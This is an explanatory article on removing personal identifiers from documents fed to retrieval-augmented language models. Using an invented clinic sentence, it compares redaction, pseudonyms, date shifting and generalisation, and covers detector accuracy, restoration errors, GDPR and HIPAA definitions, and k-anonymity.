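# Redaction, generalisation and LLM paraphrasing for removing personal identifiers from text given to language models

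## What counts as an identifier, and how retrieval puts documents in front of a model

De-identification means altering a text so that readers can no longer tell which people it concerns. Hospitals, courts and statistical offices did this long before language models existed, mostly when they released documents to outsiders. Organisations now also use it when they let large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, answer questions from internal files such as patient letters, personnel records or support tickets. The text of those files passes through several pieces of software, and other companies often run some of them, so organisations often de-identify it first.

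Four main methods remove personal identifiers from text. Redaction deletes a detail that software has detected, or replaces it with a label such as [PERSON]. A similar method replaces it with a pseudonym, an invented substitute that stays the same wherever the person appears. Generalisation replaces a detail with a broader true one, such as "in her forties" for "41". In LLM rewriting, a language model produces a new version of the whole passage. Word perturbation randomly replaces words with others, under a mathematical limit on how much the result can reveal about the original. All four methods remove information, some of which people may have wanted to ask about.

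### One sentence and its details

Here is an invented sentence of the kind a clinic's files might contain:

> Marta Okafor, 41, who runs the only dialysis unit in Harrow Bay, had a kidney transplant on 12 February 2025 and was started on amlodipine 5 mg on 3 March 2025.

Neither the woman nor the town exists. Three questions can test how well a system still works after someone has altered the sentence:

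1. What dose of amlodipine was the transplant patient started on?
2. What medicine does Marta Okafor take?
3. How many days after the transplant was amlodipine started?

The answers are 5 mg, amlodipine and 19. The dose question requires the drug name, the dose and enough context to identify the transplant patient. It would be ambiguous from the start in a transplant ward's files, where every patient is a transplant patient. The name question requires the link between a name and a medicine, and the interval question requires both dates or the gap between them.

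The details in the sentence differ in how they lead to a person.

| Detail | Kind | What it takes to reach the person |
|---|---|---|
| Marta Okafor | Direct identifier | Nothing more than the name |
| 41 | Quasi-identifier | Several other details |
| Runs the only dialysis unit | Quasi-identifier | The town, and a look at who runs the unit |
| Harrow Bay | Quasi-identifier | Several other details, or the job |
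| 12 February 2025, 3 March 2025 | Quasi-identifiers | Dated hospital or pharmacy records |
| Kidney transplant | Sensitive fact, and a quasi-identifier | Local knowledge, or hospital records |
| Amlodipine 5 mg | Sensitive fact | Very little help from this detail |

A direct identifier, such as a full name, phone number or email address, identifies one person by itself. The sentence has only one, and even a full name can be ambiguous, since a large city can have hundreds of people called John Smith. A quasi-identifier identifies a person only in combination with other details or outside knowledge. Sensitive facts are things the person would want to keep private, and they are the reason for protecting the text. Amlodipine is a common blood-pressure drug, so knowing that somebody takes it barely narrows the search. The transplant is harder to classify because it is private but also rare enough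 to help a neighbour or colleague identify the patient if they remember that someone was in hospital that February.

Sets make the effect of combination easier to follow. Write $A(d)$ for the set of people whom a detail $d$ fits. A reader who knows several details can narrow the search to the overlap

$$A(d_1) \cap A(d_2) \cap \dots \cap A(d_n),$$

and the text identifies someone when only one person is left in it. Suppose Harrow Bay has 20,000 residents and 250 of them are 41. Town and age together leave 250 candidates. If ten residents have ever had a kidney transplant, then adding the transplant probably leaves one, though no single detail came close. The job gets there faster, since only one person runs the only dialysis unit in a town. Deleting the name and the age would do nothing about that.

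The overlap also depends on the reader. Dates narrow it to one person for someone with a hospital's operating list, but barely narrow it for a stranger. Re-identification, which means working out which person an altered text is about, therefore depends heavily on outside knowledge.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, proposes a related test in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), adopted in July 2026 and open for public comment until 30 October. According to *New EDPB Guidelines on Anonymisation*, by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, the draft requires that anonymous data contain no unique combination of attributes that singles out one individual, that nobody can link it to another dataset about the same person, and that nobody can draw a specific and meaningful inference about the person from it. With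 only the name deleted, the Okafor sentence fails all three criteria. The job and town form a unique combination that links the sentence to the unit's staff page, and anyone who makes that link learns that the unit's manager has had a transplant.

### From a document to an answer

An LLM on its own can draw only on its training data, which does not include a clinic's letters. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) finds relevant passages in a document store and gives them to the model along with the question. Bodea (2025), in *Privacy Issues and Privacy-preserving Mechanisms in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, a thesis that reviews 56 works on the subject, describes the basic design as three stages: indexing, retrieval and generation. The process can be further divided into six steps.

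Before retrieval, software cleans the documents and splits them into chunks, often of a few hundred words. If a letter names Marta Okafor in its opening paragraph and lists her prescriptions on the next page, the name and the drugs may land in different chunks, and a question that asks about her prescriptions by name can then fail even though the text is unaltered. Any estimate of how much de-identification lowers performance therefore needs the same system's score on the original text as a baseline.

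An embedding model then converts each chunk into a vector, a long list of numbers. Its developers train it so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. With $f$ for the embedding model, the usual measure of closeness between a question $q$ and a chunk $c$ is the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

$$\text{sim}(q,c) = \frac{f(q)\cdot f(c)}{\lVert f(q)\rVert\,\lVert f(c)\rVert}$$

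Indexing puts these vectors into a database built for similarity search. The database, or a separate store, usually also keeps the text of each chunk, because the model will need it later.

When somebody asks a question, the system embeds it with the same model and retrieves the $k$ chunks with the highest similarity, where the operator chooses $k$. The standard measure of success is recall@k, the share of relevant passages that appear among the first $k$ results. Only one passage answers "What medicine does Marta Okafor take?", so recall@5 for that question is 1 if the passage is among the first five results and 0 otherwise. Testers average this score over many questions. Altering the stored text can harm retrieval before the LLM is involved. If "Marta Okafor" is removed from the stored sentence, the question is about as close to every other prescription in the store as it is to hers.

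In the prompting step, the application combines the retrieved chunks, the question and some standing instructions into one text and sends it to the LLM. Bodea notes that the model then draws on both the chunks and its own training to write an answer. Since 5 mg is the usual starting dose of amlodipine for adults, a model could answer the dose question correctly without any passage, so a correct answer is weak evidence that the altered passage still works. The interval question is a better test because the model can't work out the number 19 from medical knowledge.

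Many systems add steps to this basic design. Bodea lists query rewriting before the search, and reranking or compression of the chunks after it. With each added step, another model may handle the text, and possibly another company.

### Who can read the text along the way

| Step | Text involved | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting | Whole documents | The organisation, and any outside firm that converts its files |
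| Embedding | Every chunk, and later every question | The embedding provider, if the organisation rents the model |
| Indexing | Every chunk, with its vector | The storage provider, and anyone who later obtains a copy |
| Retrieving | The question and the $k$ best chunks | The storage provider, and the provider of any reranking model |
| Prompting | Instructions, question and $k$ chunks | The model provider |
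| Answering | The answer, often with excerpts | The person asking |

A hosted embedding service receives the entire collection during indexing, including letters that nobody will ever ask about. The model provider receives only the passages retrieved for each question, though these include more than the question needs. With $k$ set to five, the search for the dose question may return the Okafor sentence and four passages about other patients, all of which go to the model provider.

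The person asking normally gets only the answer. This gives little protection against an extraction attack, which is a set of questions designed to make the system reveal private content from its documents. Such an attack can bring the chunks themselves into the reply.

Anyone who later obtains the store, through a break-in, a stray backup or a badly set permission, gets everything in it. Deleting the words and keeping only the vectors would not remove the risk. In *Privacy Challenges and Solutions in RAG-Enhanced LLMs for Healthcare Chatbots*, Guan, Kwok and colleagues (2025) describe embedding inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs text from its vector, and membership inference, in which an attacker uses the system's behaviour to work out whether a given person's data is in the store. They warn that stores whose owners consider them de-identified remain open to such attacks.

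Guan and colleagues also note that the parts of a healthcare system may run on a user's device, on the organisation's own servers or in the cloud. An organisation that runs everything on its own machines avoids sending documents to outside providers. The documents may still be exposed to the person asking or to anyone who gets hold of a copy, so self-hosting addresses only some of the worries that lead people to alter their documents.

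The kind of document matters at least as much as the kind of server. Many of the 23 articles on healthcare applications in the same review concern chatbots that search textbooks and guidelines, such as a thyroid disease assistant that draws on 61 such works. These stores contain no patient information, so personal details enter only through what users type. Another system in the review searches electronic medical records to save clinicians reading time, and its store is full of sentences like the one about Marta Okafor.

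### What the law calls pseudonymised, anonymous and de-identified

Article 4(5) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, defines pseudonymisation as processing personal data so that nobody can attribute it to a specific person without additional information, which the organisation must keep separately and protect. Under Recital 26, data that someone could attribute to a person using that information still concerns an identifiable person, while the GDPR does not apply to anonymous information. Whether a person is identifiable depends on all the means that the organisation or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to identify them.

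In *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), known as EDPS v SRB, the Court of Justice of the EU held that pseudonymised data is not necessarily personal data in every case and for every person, so it may not be personal for a recipient without the key. An EU agency had passed pseudonymised comments to the auditor Deloitte. The court added that the agency's duty to inform the commenters depended on its own position when it collected the data, regardless of whether Deloitte could identify them. The case arose under the EU institutions' own data protection regulation, whose definitions match the GDPR's.

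In November 2025 the European Commission proposed narrowing the GDPR's definition of personal data. Information would not be personal for an entity without "means reasonably likely to be used" to identify the individual, according to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Proposes Revisions to GDPR and Other Digital Rules*. The member states rejected that change in the position they agreed on 21 October 2026, which keeps the existing definition and adds standards for pseudonymisation, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Negotiations then had to wait for the European Parliament's position.

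The US health privacy law, HIPAA, offers two routes to de-identification in section 164.514(b) of its regulations. Safe Harbor requires removing 18 kinds of identifier, including names, most places smaller than a state and all parts of dates except the year. The organisation must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining text could identify someone. The Okafor sentence would lose its name, town and exact dates but could keep "41", and the question about the interval could no longer be answered. Expert determination requires a person with statistical expertise to find, and document, that the risk of identification by an anticipated recipient is "very small". Because this route has no list of identifiers to remove, an expert could accept a text that keeps the 19-day gap.

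### Utility and remaining identifying detail

Altering a text can change its utility and how much identifying detail remains. Utility is how well the text still serves its purpose, which here means finding the right passage and answering correctly. Remaining identifying detail is whatever a reader could still use to work out whom the text concerns. A loss of utility does not necessarily mean that privacy has improved, as some small deletions from the example show.

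Deleting only the name leaves two of the three questions answerable, those about dose and interval, but the sentence still points to one woman through the dialysis unit. Deleting the clause about the unit and the town as well leaves the same two questions answerable, and a reader without hospital records then has no practical way to tell which 41-year-old the sentence concerns.

Conversely, deleting "5 mg" from that shorter version leaves only enough information to answer the interval question, but the sentence identifies Marta Okafor exactly as well as before, because the dose never helped to identify her.

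Utility also depends on what people ask, so a clinic that never needs intervals loses nothing when exact dates are removed. Identifying detail depends on what a reader already knows or can look up, so a nurse on the ward, a neighbour and a stranger on another continent would each learn different amounts about the person from the same words. A correct answer to the name question is useful when a nurse with a reason to know asks it, but is a disclosure when a stranger does. An evaluator therefore has to run two tests on the same altered text, one with the questions its users will ask and one with the knowledge an attacker could plausibly have.

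## Replacing names and numbers with labels or pseudonyms

Software can replace only the personal details it finds. If it misses "Harrow Bay", the town's name reaches the embedding provider, the index and the model provider exactly as the clinic typed it. Detection therefore limits every method in this section, whatever replacement the software uses.

### How software finds the details

Some identifiers have a fixed form. An email address has an @ sign between two strings, and a payment card number has 13 to 19 digits, the last of which is calculated from the others. A regular expression, which describes a pattern of characters, can find such strings, and checking the last digit rules out most long numbers that only look like card numbers. Regular expressions also work well for dates such as "12 February 2025".

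Names and places have no fixed form, so programs find them through named-entity recognition (NER). A model trained on text with marked names decides whether each word belongs to a person's name, a place name or neither. The model uses context as well as spelling. For example, the words "who runs" after "Marta Okafor" make it much more likely that the name refers to a person than a place.

Microsoft Presidio, a widely used open-source tool, combines regular expressions, rules and an NER model from the spaCy software library, according to *Locale-Conditioned Few-Shot Prompting Mitigates Demonstration Regurgitation in On-Device PII Substitution* (2026). The GLiNER family of models has a more flexible design, as Zaratiana, Lewis and Hurn-Maloney (2026) explain in *GLiNER2-PII*. The operator supplies the text and a list of types, such as "person", "town" and "job title", and the model returns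 matching stretches of text with confidence scores, so adding a type doesn't require training a new model. Even with a long list, the model may miss the clause "who runs the only dialysis unit", which contains no name, number or formal title.

### Precision, recall and what slips through

Precision is the share of a detector's marks that really are personal details. Recall is the share of the personal details that it marked. With TP for correct finds, FP for false alarms and FN for misses,

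$$\text{precision}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP},\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{TP}{TP+FN}.$$

Suppose the clinic wants to hide five details in the Okafor sentence (the name, the age, the town and both dates), and a detector marks the name, the town, both dates and the word "amlodipine". Four of its five marks are right, and it found four of the five details, so precision and recall are both 0.8. Replacing "amlodipine" ruins the dose and name questions without protecting anyone. The age, "41", stays in the text because the software changes only what the detector has marked.

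In tests reported in *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (Deußer, Hahnbück and colleagues, 2026), the software replaced three of the four answer options in a medical exam question with labels because it mistook the names of protein classes for products.

A system with high precision can still miss most personal details. The most precise system in *PIIBench* (2026), a collection of test data from many sources, had a precision of 0.70 and a recall of 0.02, so it left about 98 of every 100 details in place. Presidio had the best combined score there, with a precision of 0.15 and a recall of 0.13, under a strict rule that counts a detection only if its boundaries and type both match.

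Detectors also do much better on some kinds of detail than on others. Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, tested a detector that OpenAI released in 2026. Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, averaged 0.78 for email addresses and 0.76 for phone numbers but 0.49 for postal addresses and 0.40 for people's names. On synthetic medical text, its recall was 0.82 but its precision was only 0.32. *REDACT* (2026) found an even wider spread in Presidio, whose recall was 0.07 for the most sensitive details and 0.02 for details the writer gave only in part. Two general language models, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, found about three quarters of the most sensitive details.

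Adding patterns to an NER model helps it catch many more personal details. *Veil-Then-Reveal* (Elmahallawy, Shaaban and Carroll, 2026) describes a system that runs on the user's device and replaces personal details before a prompt leaves it. Its detector combines Presidio, a large spaCy model and extra patterns for numbers and dates. In 10,000 synthetic documents containing 11,322 personal details, it missed 240 (97.9% recall), compared with 1,131 without the extra patterns. Two earlier systems, Rescriber and Hide-and-Seek (HaS), missed 1,941 and 2,677. HaS found under 3% of the social security, phone and card numbers.

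The measure is lenient because any overlap counts as a find, so marking "Marta" would count as finding "Marta Okafor". The synthetic documents also come from templates. On 664 real user prompts, 27.0% of the personal values still appeared word for word in the text that Veil-Then-Reveal sent out, down from 95.1% with no protection.

The more personal details a document contains, the more likely a detector is to miss at least one. If it finds each detail with probability $r$ and its errors are independent, it finds all $n$ details with probability $r^n$. At a recall of 0.979, the probability for a letter with 26 details is $0.979^{26} \approx 0.58$, so about four letters in ten would still contain at least one missed detail.

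Beskorovainyi (2026), in *Reversible Pseudonymisation of Documents Sent to External LLMs*, measured this effect in Russian and UK English. The benchmark covers five existing tools, a baseline that uses only patterns, and pii-roundtrip, an engine that Beskorovainyi built on two of the tools. It uses 1,000 synthetic contracts, letters, personnel papers and medical discharge summaries in each language, with about 30 values to hide in a Russian document and 26 in a UK one. The benchmark counts a text as leaked if any original value remains in it.

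| Test data | System | Identifying numbers found | Names, addresses and organisations found | Texts with a leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short Russian texts | pii-guard | 97.7% | 99.5% | 0.7% |
| UK English passages | GLiNER Guard | 96.4% | 98.7% | 4.0% |
| Russian documents | pii-guard | 92.4% | 73.4% | 60.8% |
| Russian documents | pii-roundtrip | 100% | 99.9% | 0.3% |
| UK documents | GLiNER Guard | 95.4% | 88.9% | 58.3% |
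| UK documents | Presidio | 92.5% | 58.5% | 61.1% |
| UK documents | pii-roundtrip | 100% | 99.98% | 0.2% |

Documents leaked more often than short texts, and their length explains only part of the increase. About 40% of the documents contained typos and odd formats, such as numbers written as words, and GLiNER Guard leaked in 86.0% of the noisy UK documents against 38.3% of the clean ones. It also sometimes hid a person's name in the body of a letter but missed it in the signature. To prevent this, the pii-roundtrip engine masks every mention of any name it finds at least once.

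The engine's leak rates probably make it look better than it is. Beskorovainyi had already improved it on six earlier rounds of documents from the same generator, and the engine and the generator share the code that checks identifying numbers. The other tools ran with their documented settings, without this tuning.

### Replacements for the Okafor sentence

If a detector finds all five details, the software can delete them, replace each with a label for its type, number the labels so that each distinct person, place or date has its own, or replace the details with realistic pseudonyms.

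| Replacement | The sentence afterwards |
|---|---|
| Deletion | , who runs the only dialysis unit in , had a kidney transplant on and was started on amlodipine 5 mg on . |
| Type labels | [PERSON], [AGE], who runs the only dialysis unit in [PLACE], had a kidney transplant on [DATE] and was started on amlodipine 5 mg on [DATE]. |
| Numbered labels | [PERSON_1], [AGE_1], who runs the only dialysis unit in [PLACE_1], had a kidney transplant on [DATE_1] and was started on amlodipine 5 mg on [DATE_2]. |
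| Realistic pseudonyms | Helen Brandt, 44, who runs the only dialysis unit in Dunmere Point, had a kidney transplant on 4 November 2024 and was started on amlodipine 5 mg on 23 November 2024. |

Deletion and type labels are both forms of redaction, and nobody can undo them from the altered text. Numbered labels work as plain pseudonyms because each one always stands for the same thing. If the organisation keeps a table matching each substitute to its original, it can reverse both numbered labels and realistic pseudonyms, and software can put the originals back into the model's answer. The model receives the same text with or without a table.

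| Replacement | Dose question | Name question | Interval question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 5 mg | No answer | No answer |
| Type labels | 5 mg | No answer | No answer |
| Numbered labels | 5 mg | Amlodipine, if the question gets the same label | No number, but the two restored dates |
| Realistic pseudonyms, each date replaced separately | 5 mg | Amlodipine, if the question gets the same pseudonym | A wrong number |
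| Realistic pseudonyms, both dates shifted together | 5 mg | Amlodipine, if the question gets the same pseudonym | 19 |

The dose question works in every case because it contains no personal details. The name question works only if software looks up "Marta Okafor" in the table and replaces it in the question before the search. Otherwise, the search looks for her real name in a store that no longer contains it. Realistic pseudonyms could cause a worse problem than a failed search, since another patient may really have the invented name.

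### What labels do to answers

Type labels remove the distinctions between identifiers of the same type. Suppose the next sentence of the letter is "Her sister Ruth takes ramipril." After labelling, one [PERSON] takes amlodipine and another [PERSON] takes ramipril, and in a longer letter a model can easily confuse the two. The two dates also get the same label, so the sentence no longer shows whether the prescription came on the day of the transplant or a year later.

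Deußer and colleagues measured the cost of this merging with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. They replaced entities in the questions of MuSR, a test of reasoning over long stories in which an average item mentions nine different entities 67 times, and restored the originals in the answers before scoring. The model scored 0.70 with numbered labels, 0.58 with type labels and 0.52 when one generic marker covered everything. On the original text it scored 0.70 to 0.73, so numbering recovered nearly all of the loss. (They call type labels "generalization", but a label gives no broader true description.)

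The same numbered labels did badly on RGB, a benchmark in which the model must answer from several retrieved passages, some of them irrelevant. GPT-4o mini's score fell from 0.80 to 0.32, and the other four models lost between 22 and 44 points. Of the eleven benchmarks, RGB is the closest to a RAG system, although it supplies the passages and so doesn't test the search. Deußer and colleagues think RGB depends on the specific names and numbers that labels hide. Some of the loss may also come from formatting errors, since a model that writes a label slightly wrong gets no credit even if it understood the passage.

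Numbered labels such as [DATE_1] and [DATE_2] keep two dates distinct but drop their order and the time between them. When numbered money labels replaced the exchange rates $1.36 and $1.40, GPT-4o mini wrongly concluded that the euro had fallen. When numbered place labels replaced "Earth" and "Sun", it got the cause of a solar eclipse wrong. Telling the model that the text had been anonymised made no consistent difference.

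Replacing identifiers does much less harm to tasks that judge a whole document. In *Redakto*, Saha, Röhr and Bießmann (2026) trained three models to predict from case documents whether the European Court of Human Rights would find a violation, then tested them on redacted versions. The documents averaged 86 private entities. The best model scored 0.86 on the originals, 0.86 with type labels, 0.85 with random strings and 0.84 with a single generic marker. These classification results are weak evidence of how well a clinic's chatbot would handle redacted text, because the answer to a question about one patient's dose or dates depends on a few words.

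Writing tasks fall somewhere in between. In a cover letter or business email, the model mostly has to put each label in the right place, and once software restores the originals, the result is usually close to what the unaltered prompt would have produced. Some systems add a short description to the label, such as "a large software company" next to [ORG_1]. This can help a model tailor a cover letter to the employer, but some models copy the description clumsily into the letter, and it makes the employer easier to guess. Realistic pseudonyms are harder to recognise as replacements, but a letter written for the substitute firm may not suit the real one.

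### Moving dates without losing the interval

Adding the same number of days to every date leaves the gaps between them alone. If $a$ and $b$ are the two dates and $\Delta$ is the shift, then

$$(b+\Delta)-(a+\Delta)=b-a.$$

The pseudonymised sentence above shifts its dates back 100 days. The transplant moves from 12 February 2025 to 4 November 2024 and the prescription from 3 March 2025 to 23 November 2024, so the model can still work out that they were 19 days apart. If the software had picked a new date for each, it might have put the transplant on 30 August 2021 and the prescription on 9 January 2017. The model would then calculate that the drug was prescribed 1,694 days before the operation, and nothing in the text would show that this was wrong.

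Elmahallawy and colleagues ran into this problem in a real prompt about an article whose author had revised it 878 days after writing it. By default, their system encrypts each date separately into another valid date, which turned the gap into 26,599 days and reversed the order. They compared several schemes on 97 shared chat conversations containing two dates each. They asked a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, which date came first, whether each was before or after a stated "today", and what date fell seven days after the date mentioned second.

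| Dates in the prompt | Order right | Past or future right | Seven days later right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 100% | 73.2% | 100% |
| Each encrypted separately | 53.6% | 24.7% | 0.0% |
| All shifted by one secret offset | 100% | 5.2% | 97.9% |
| All shifted, and "today" shifted too | 100% | 77.3% | 97.9% |

The low score for past and future comes from the test's design, which set "today" between the two dates, so a shift of several years usually moved both to the same side of it. Shifting "today" as well corrects the answers, but the same authors point out that this reveals the size of the shift, because the model provider knows the real date and can subtract. A clinic would also have to choose between wrong answers and revealing the shift with a question such as "How long ago was the transplant?"

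Shifting every date by the same offset hides less than encrypting each date separately. Elmahallawy and colleagues allow offsets of up to 4,000 days, about eleven years, in either direction. They exclude multiples of seven, which would keep every date on its original weekday, and offsets close to a whole number of years, which would keep the season. The gaps between dates stay the same, so someone with dated hospital records could look for a transplant followed by a new prescription 19 days later. If the detector misses the transplant date in a letter's heading but shifts it in the body, a reader can also compare the two, work out the offset and recover every other date.

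Their system draws a new date offset for each document. In a clinic's store, the transplant may be in one letter and the prescription in another. Calculating the interval between them then requires the same offset for all of a patient's documents, so anyone who works out that offset can recover more of the patient's dates.

### Putting the originals back

Reversible pseudonyms let an organisation send altered text to an outside model and still show its staff real names. Veil-Then-Reveal has two ways of making the substitutes. For numbers with a fixed layout it uses format-preserving encryption, a cipher whose output has the same form as its input, so that the invented social security number 479-13-8850 becomes 790-88-0367. The user's device can reverse this with the key alone. For names it computes a keyed hash, a scrambled number that nobody can predict without the key, and uses it to pick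 from a list $P$ of plausible names:

$$i = H_K(\text{"marta okafor"}) \bmod |P|.$$

With the same key, a name always maps to the same entry. If another person already has that entry, the software tries the next candidate. A hash can't be reversed, so the device also keeps a table of substitutes and originals for the session.

When the model repeated a substitute exactly, the device restored it every time. The share of substitutes repeated exactly ranged from 42.2% for Llama-3.2-3B to 79.7% for Phi-3.5-mini. These rates overstate the loss, because a good answer often has no reason to mention every name in the prompt. In a larger run with the Llama model, 38.2% of the original values reached the user, compared with 38.4% when the prompt was sent unaltered.

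Errors in restoring realistic substitutes are hard to notice, though. If the model shortens the substitute "Helen Brandt" to "Ms Brandt", an exact search for the full name finds nothing, and the wrong name stays in the answer, where it looks normal. A reader is more likely to notice an unrestored [PERSON_1]. In one of the worked examples from Veil-Then-Reveal, the software replaced a man's name, Richmond, with "Samantha Leonard", the model wrote "her", and the pronoun stayed after the software restored the real name.

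Beskorovainyi tested restoration by having two open models, of 9 and 12 billion parameters, write a summary and a reply letter for each of 190 documents per language. In UK English, pii-roundtrip restored over 99.9% of the labels that the models used, both overall and for names. In Russian, with the weaker of the two models, it restored 98.9% of all labels but only 94.6% of name labels. Russian surnames change their endings with grammatical case, and pii-roundtrip often restored them in the plural or the wrong gender. Earlier versions restored about 89%, then 94% to 95%, of Russian names, on different sets of documents.

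Other failures in the benchmark involved the labels themselves. One model omitted the closing slash from 29 tags in a single answer. A strict parser lost all 29, while a more lenient one recovered them. Models also invented labels, often [ORG_2] in replies to documents that name only one organisation, and these cannot be restored because the table has no entry for them. An early version of pii-roundtrip gave people with the same surname the same label, so a landlord and a tenant shared one and the restored text could name the wrong person. Beskorovainyi considers this worse than a leak because the user is unlikely to notice.

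If the software replaces real names with labels before sending text to the model and puts them back into every answer, this helps protect the names from the model provider, but a user can still get them through an extraction attack.

### Consistent pseudonyms also link

A consistent pseudonym lets a model connect "Marta Okafor had a transplant" on one page with "Marta Okafor takes amlodipine" on another. Anyone who can read the altered text can make the same connection. Elmahallawy and colleagues acknowledge in their privacy analysis that their substitutes reveal, by design, the type and position of each detail, the format it keeps and which mentions in a session refer to the same value.

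Suppose outsiders know that the clinic serves Harrow Bay, where 250 residents are aged 41 and ten residents have had a kidney transplant. One letter gives only a patient's age, 41, and another mentions only her transplant. If she has a different label in each letter, a reader has no sure way to connect the two. If both letters call her [PERSON_1], the reader can look for a 41-year-old who has had a transplant, and probably only one resident fits. Each further letter under the same label can narrow the search more, even if the detector made no mistakes.

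Veil-Then-Reveal limits linking by deriving a new key for every session, so the same person gets unrelated substitutes in two conversations. That suits someone who pastes a letter into a chatbot. It is harder to protect a document store, where text stays in the index for months and is used to answer thousands of questions. If each patient has one pseudonym across the whole store, anyone who steals a copy gets a complete file on each patient, though without the name. Using a new pseudonym in every letter removes that link for the thief but also for the model, which can no longer count the days from a transplant in one letter to a prescription in another.

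## Generalising details instead of removing them

Generalisation keeps a sentence readable and true by making its details broader. Sweeney (2002), in *Achieving k-anonymity privacy protection using generalization and suppression*, defines it as replacing a value with a less specific one that is faithful to the original. A realistic pseudonym also keeps the sentence readable, but it introduces false details, as when Marta Okafor became a 44-year-old in Dunmere Point.

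In mathematical terms, a generalisation is a many-to-one function $g$. It sends every age from 40 to 49 to "in her forties", so someone who reads that phrase knows only that the original belongs to the set

$$g^{-1}(\text{in her forties}) = \{40, 41, \dots, 49\}.$$

A type label such as [AGE] is the extreme case of generalisation, because it keeps only the category. A pseudonym replaces one original value with a false one.

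Sweeney arranges the possible replacements for a value in a hierarchy. The American postcode 02138 can become 0213\*, then 021\*\*, and finally \*\*\*\*\*, which is the same as deleting it. "Harrow Bay" could become "a town on the north coast", "a coastal town", "a town" and finally [PLACE]. Sánchez and Batet (2014) describe a practical advantage of the middle steps in *C-sanitized*. Blacked-out words show an attacker that a document is sensitive, while replacing "AIDS" with "disease" does not.

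### Hiding each record among k

How far up the hierarchy to generalise a detail depends on how many people the result has to match. The best-known standard, k-anonymity, requires every combination of quasi-identifiers in a table to appear in at least $k$ records. In this invented table, the quasi-identifiers are age and town.

| Age | Town | Age, generalised | Town, generalised | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
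| 41 | Harrow Bay | 40–49 | Coast | Amlodipine |
| 46 | Pell Sands | 40–49 | Coast | Ramipril |
| 52 | Coldmere | 50–59 | Inland | Amlodipine |
| 57 | Upper Thane | 50–59 | Inland | Amlodipine |

Each person has a unique combination in the original columns, but each combination appears twice in the generalised columns, so the table is 2-anonymous. Someone who knows that a patient is 41 and lives in Harrow Bay can't tell which of the first two rows is hers.

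Sweeney had shown why such a standard was needed, using a real table. According to the PhD thesis *Lowering the cost of anonymization*, a Massachusetts insurance body compiled records of state employees' hospital visits in 1997 and shared them with researchers. It removed the names but kept postcode, date of birth and gender. Sweeney bought the state's voter list for $20, found that only one hospital record matched the governor's details, and sent him his medical information by post.

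The last two rows of the invented table both list amlodipine, so anyone who knows that a 52-year-old from Coldmere is in the table learns that she takes it, even without knowing which row is hers. A stricter standard, l-diversity, addresses this gap by also requiring variety in the sensitive values within each group.

### Why free text resists the standard

To make a table k-anonymous, someone must first decide which columns are quasi-identifiers, but a letter has no columns. Sánchez and Batet point out that any combination of terms in a text, of any size, may identify a person, and that a sensitive fact, such as the kidney transplant, can also help to identify someone.

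People also disagree about what to mark. In *Anonymisation Models for Text Data*, Lison, Pilán and colleagues (2021) asked five researchers to mark whatever could identify the subjects of eight Wikipedia biographies. The researchers mostly agreed on direct identifiers but disagreed about professions and roles such as "founder". Their overall agreement was 0.36, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

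Several methods apply the idea to text anyway. K-safety, as Lison and colleagues describe it, allows a term to stay only if it also fits at least $K-1$ other protected entities. This requires a full list of the terms associated with every entity, which is feasible for a fixed set of diseases but hardly for the residents of a town. Another method, t-plausibility, works on a single document and requires that at least $t$ different originals could have produced the generalised text. If "in her forties" covers ten ages and "a coastal town" covers 30 towns, 300 originals are possible. However, most of them may describe nobody, so the text can still fit only one living person.

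A more direct approach is to estimate how many people a text fits. Zheng, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Reasoning with LLMs for Privacy Risk Estimation*, built a method called BRANCH that does this with a language model. The model puts the personal details in order, works out which ones depend on each other, and estimates how common each is among people who have the earlier ones. If $n$ is the size of the population and $X_1,\dots,X_j$ are the details, the estimate is

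$$k = n \cdot P(X_1,\dots,X_j).$$

With OpenAI's o3-mini, BRANCH's estimate of $k$, the number of people who fit a text, was within a factor of five of the human annotators' value for 73% of the test documents. For about 12%, it overestimated $k$ by more than a factor of five, which makes a text look safer than it is. When o3-mini was asked to reason step by step without BRANCH, its errors were sometimes much larger. For one post that fitted a single person, it estimated 2.5 million.

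Li, Yu and Hirschberg (2026), in *Beyond Direct Identifiers*, use a simplified version to score prompts before they leave a user's device, and warn that nobody has calibrated its estimates against real population statistics. When the model has too little information to estimate the starting population, their version assumes 400 million people, so a text about an obscure place could get a reassuring score only because the model lacks information about it.

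### The Okafor sentence at two levels

A light generalisation of the example passage replaces the name with "a woman" and moves each quasi-identifier up a step:

> A woman in her forties who runs a dialysis unit in a coastal town had a kidney transplant in February 2025 and started amlodipine 5 mg in March 2025.

A heavy one goes further:

> An adult who works in health care on the coast had a major operation and started taking amlodipine 5 mg in 2025.

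Both are true of Marta Okafor. Suppose the coast has 30 towns the size of Harrow Bay, each with one dialysis unit, and that women in their forties run six of these units. A stranger who reads the units' staff pages has six candidates for the light version. At Harrow Bay's rate of ten transplants per 20,000 residents, the expected number of transplant patients among six people is 0.003, so a reader who knows that one of the managers had a transplant has found her. For the heavy version, suppose the coast has 30,000 health workers, one in 50 of them had a major operation that year, and one in 20 of those started on this dose. That gives

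$$k \approx 30{,}000 \times \tfrac{1}{50} \times \tfrac{1}{20} = 30.$$

| Question | Light generalisation | Heavy generalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Dose | 5 mg | 5 mg is in the text, but nothing shows that this is a transplant patient |
| Name | No answer | No answer |
| Interval | Between 1 and 58 days | Anything up to 364 days |

Of these three questions, a reader can answer only the dose question from either the light version or type labels. The light version is more useful for vaguer questions. For example, a doctor can tell from it that a transplant patient started amlodipine within two months of the operation, because the gap is at most 58 days. The doctor could not tell this from two [DATE] labels.

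Generalising the dates could also keep the interval between them. "Had a kidney transplant in early 2025 and was started on amlodipine 5 mg 19 days later" is true, less specific than the two dates, and still contains the answer to the third question. The exact gap would still help someone with dated hospital records identify the patient, as it does after date shifting.

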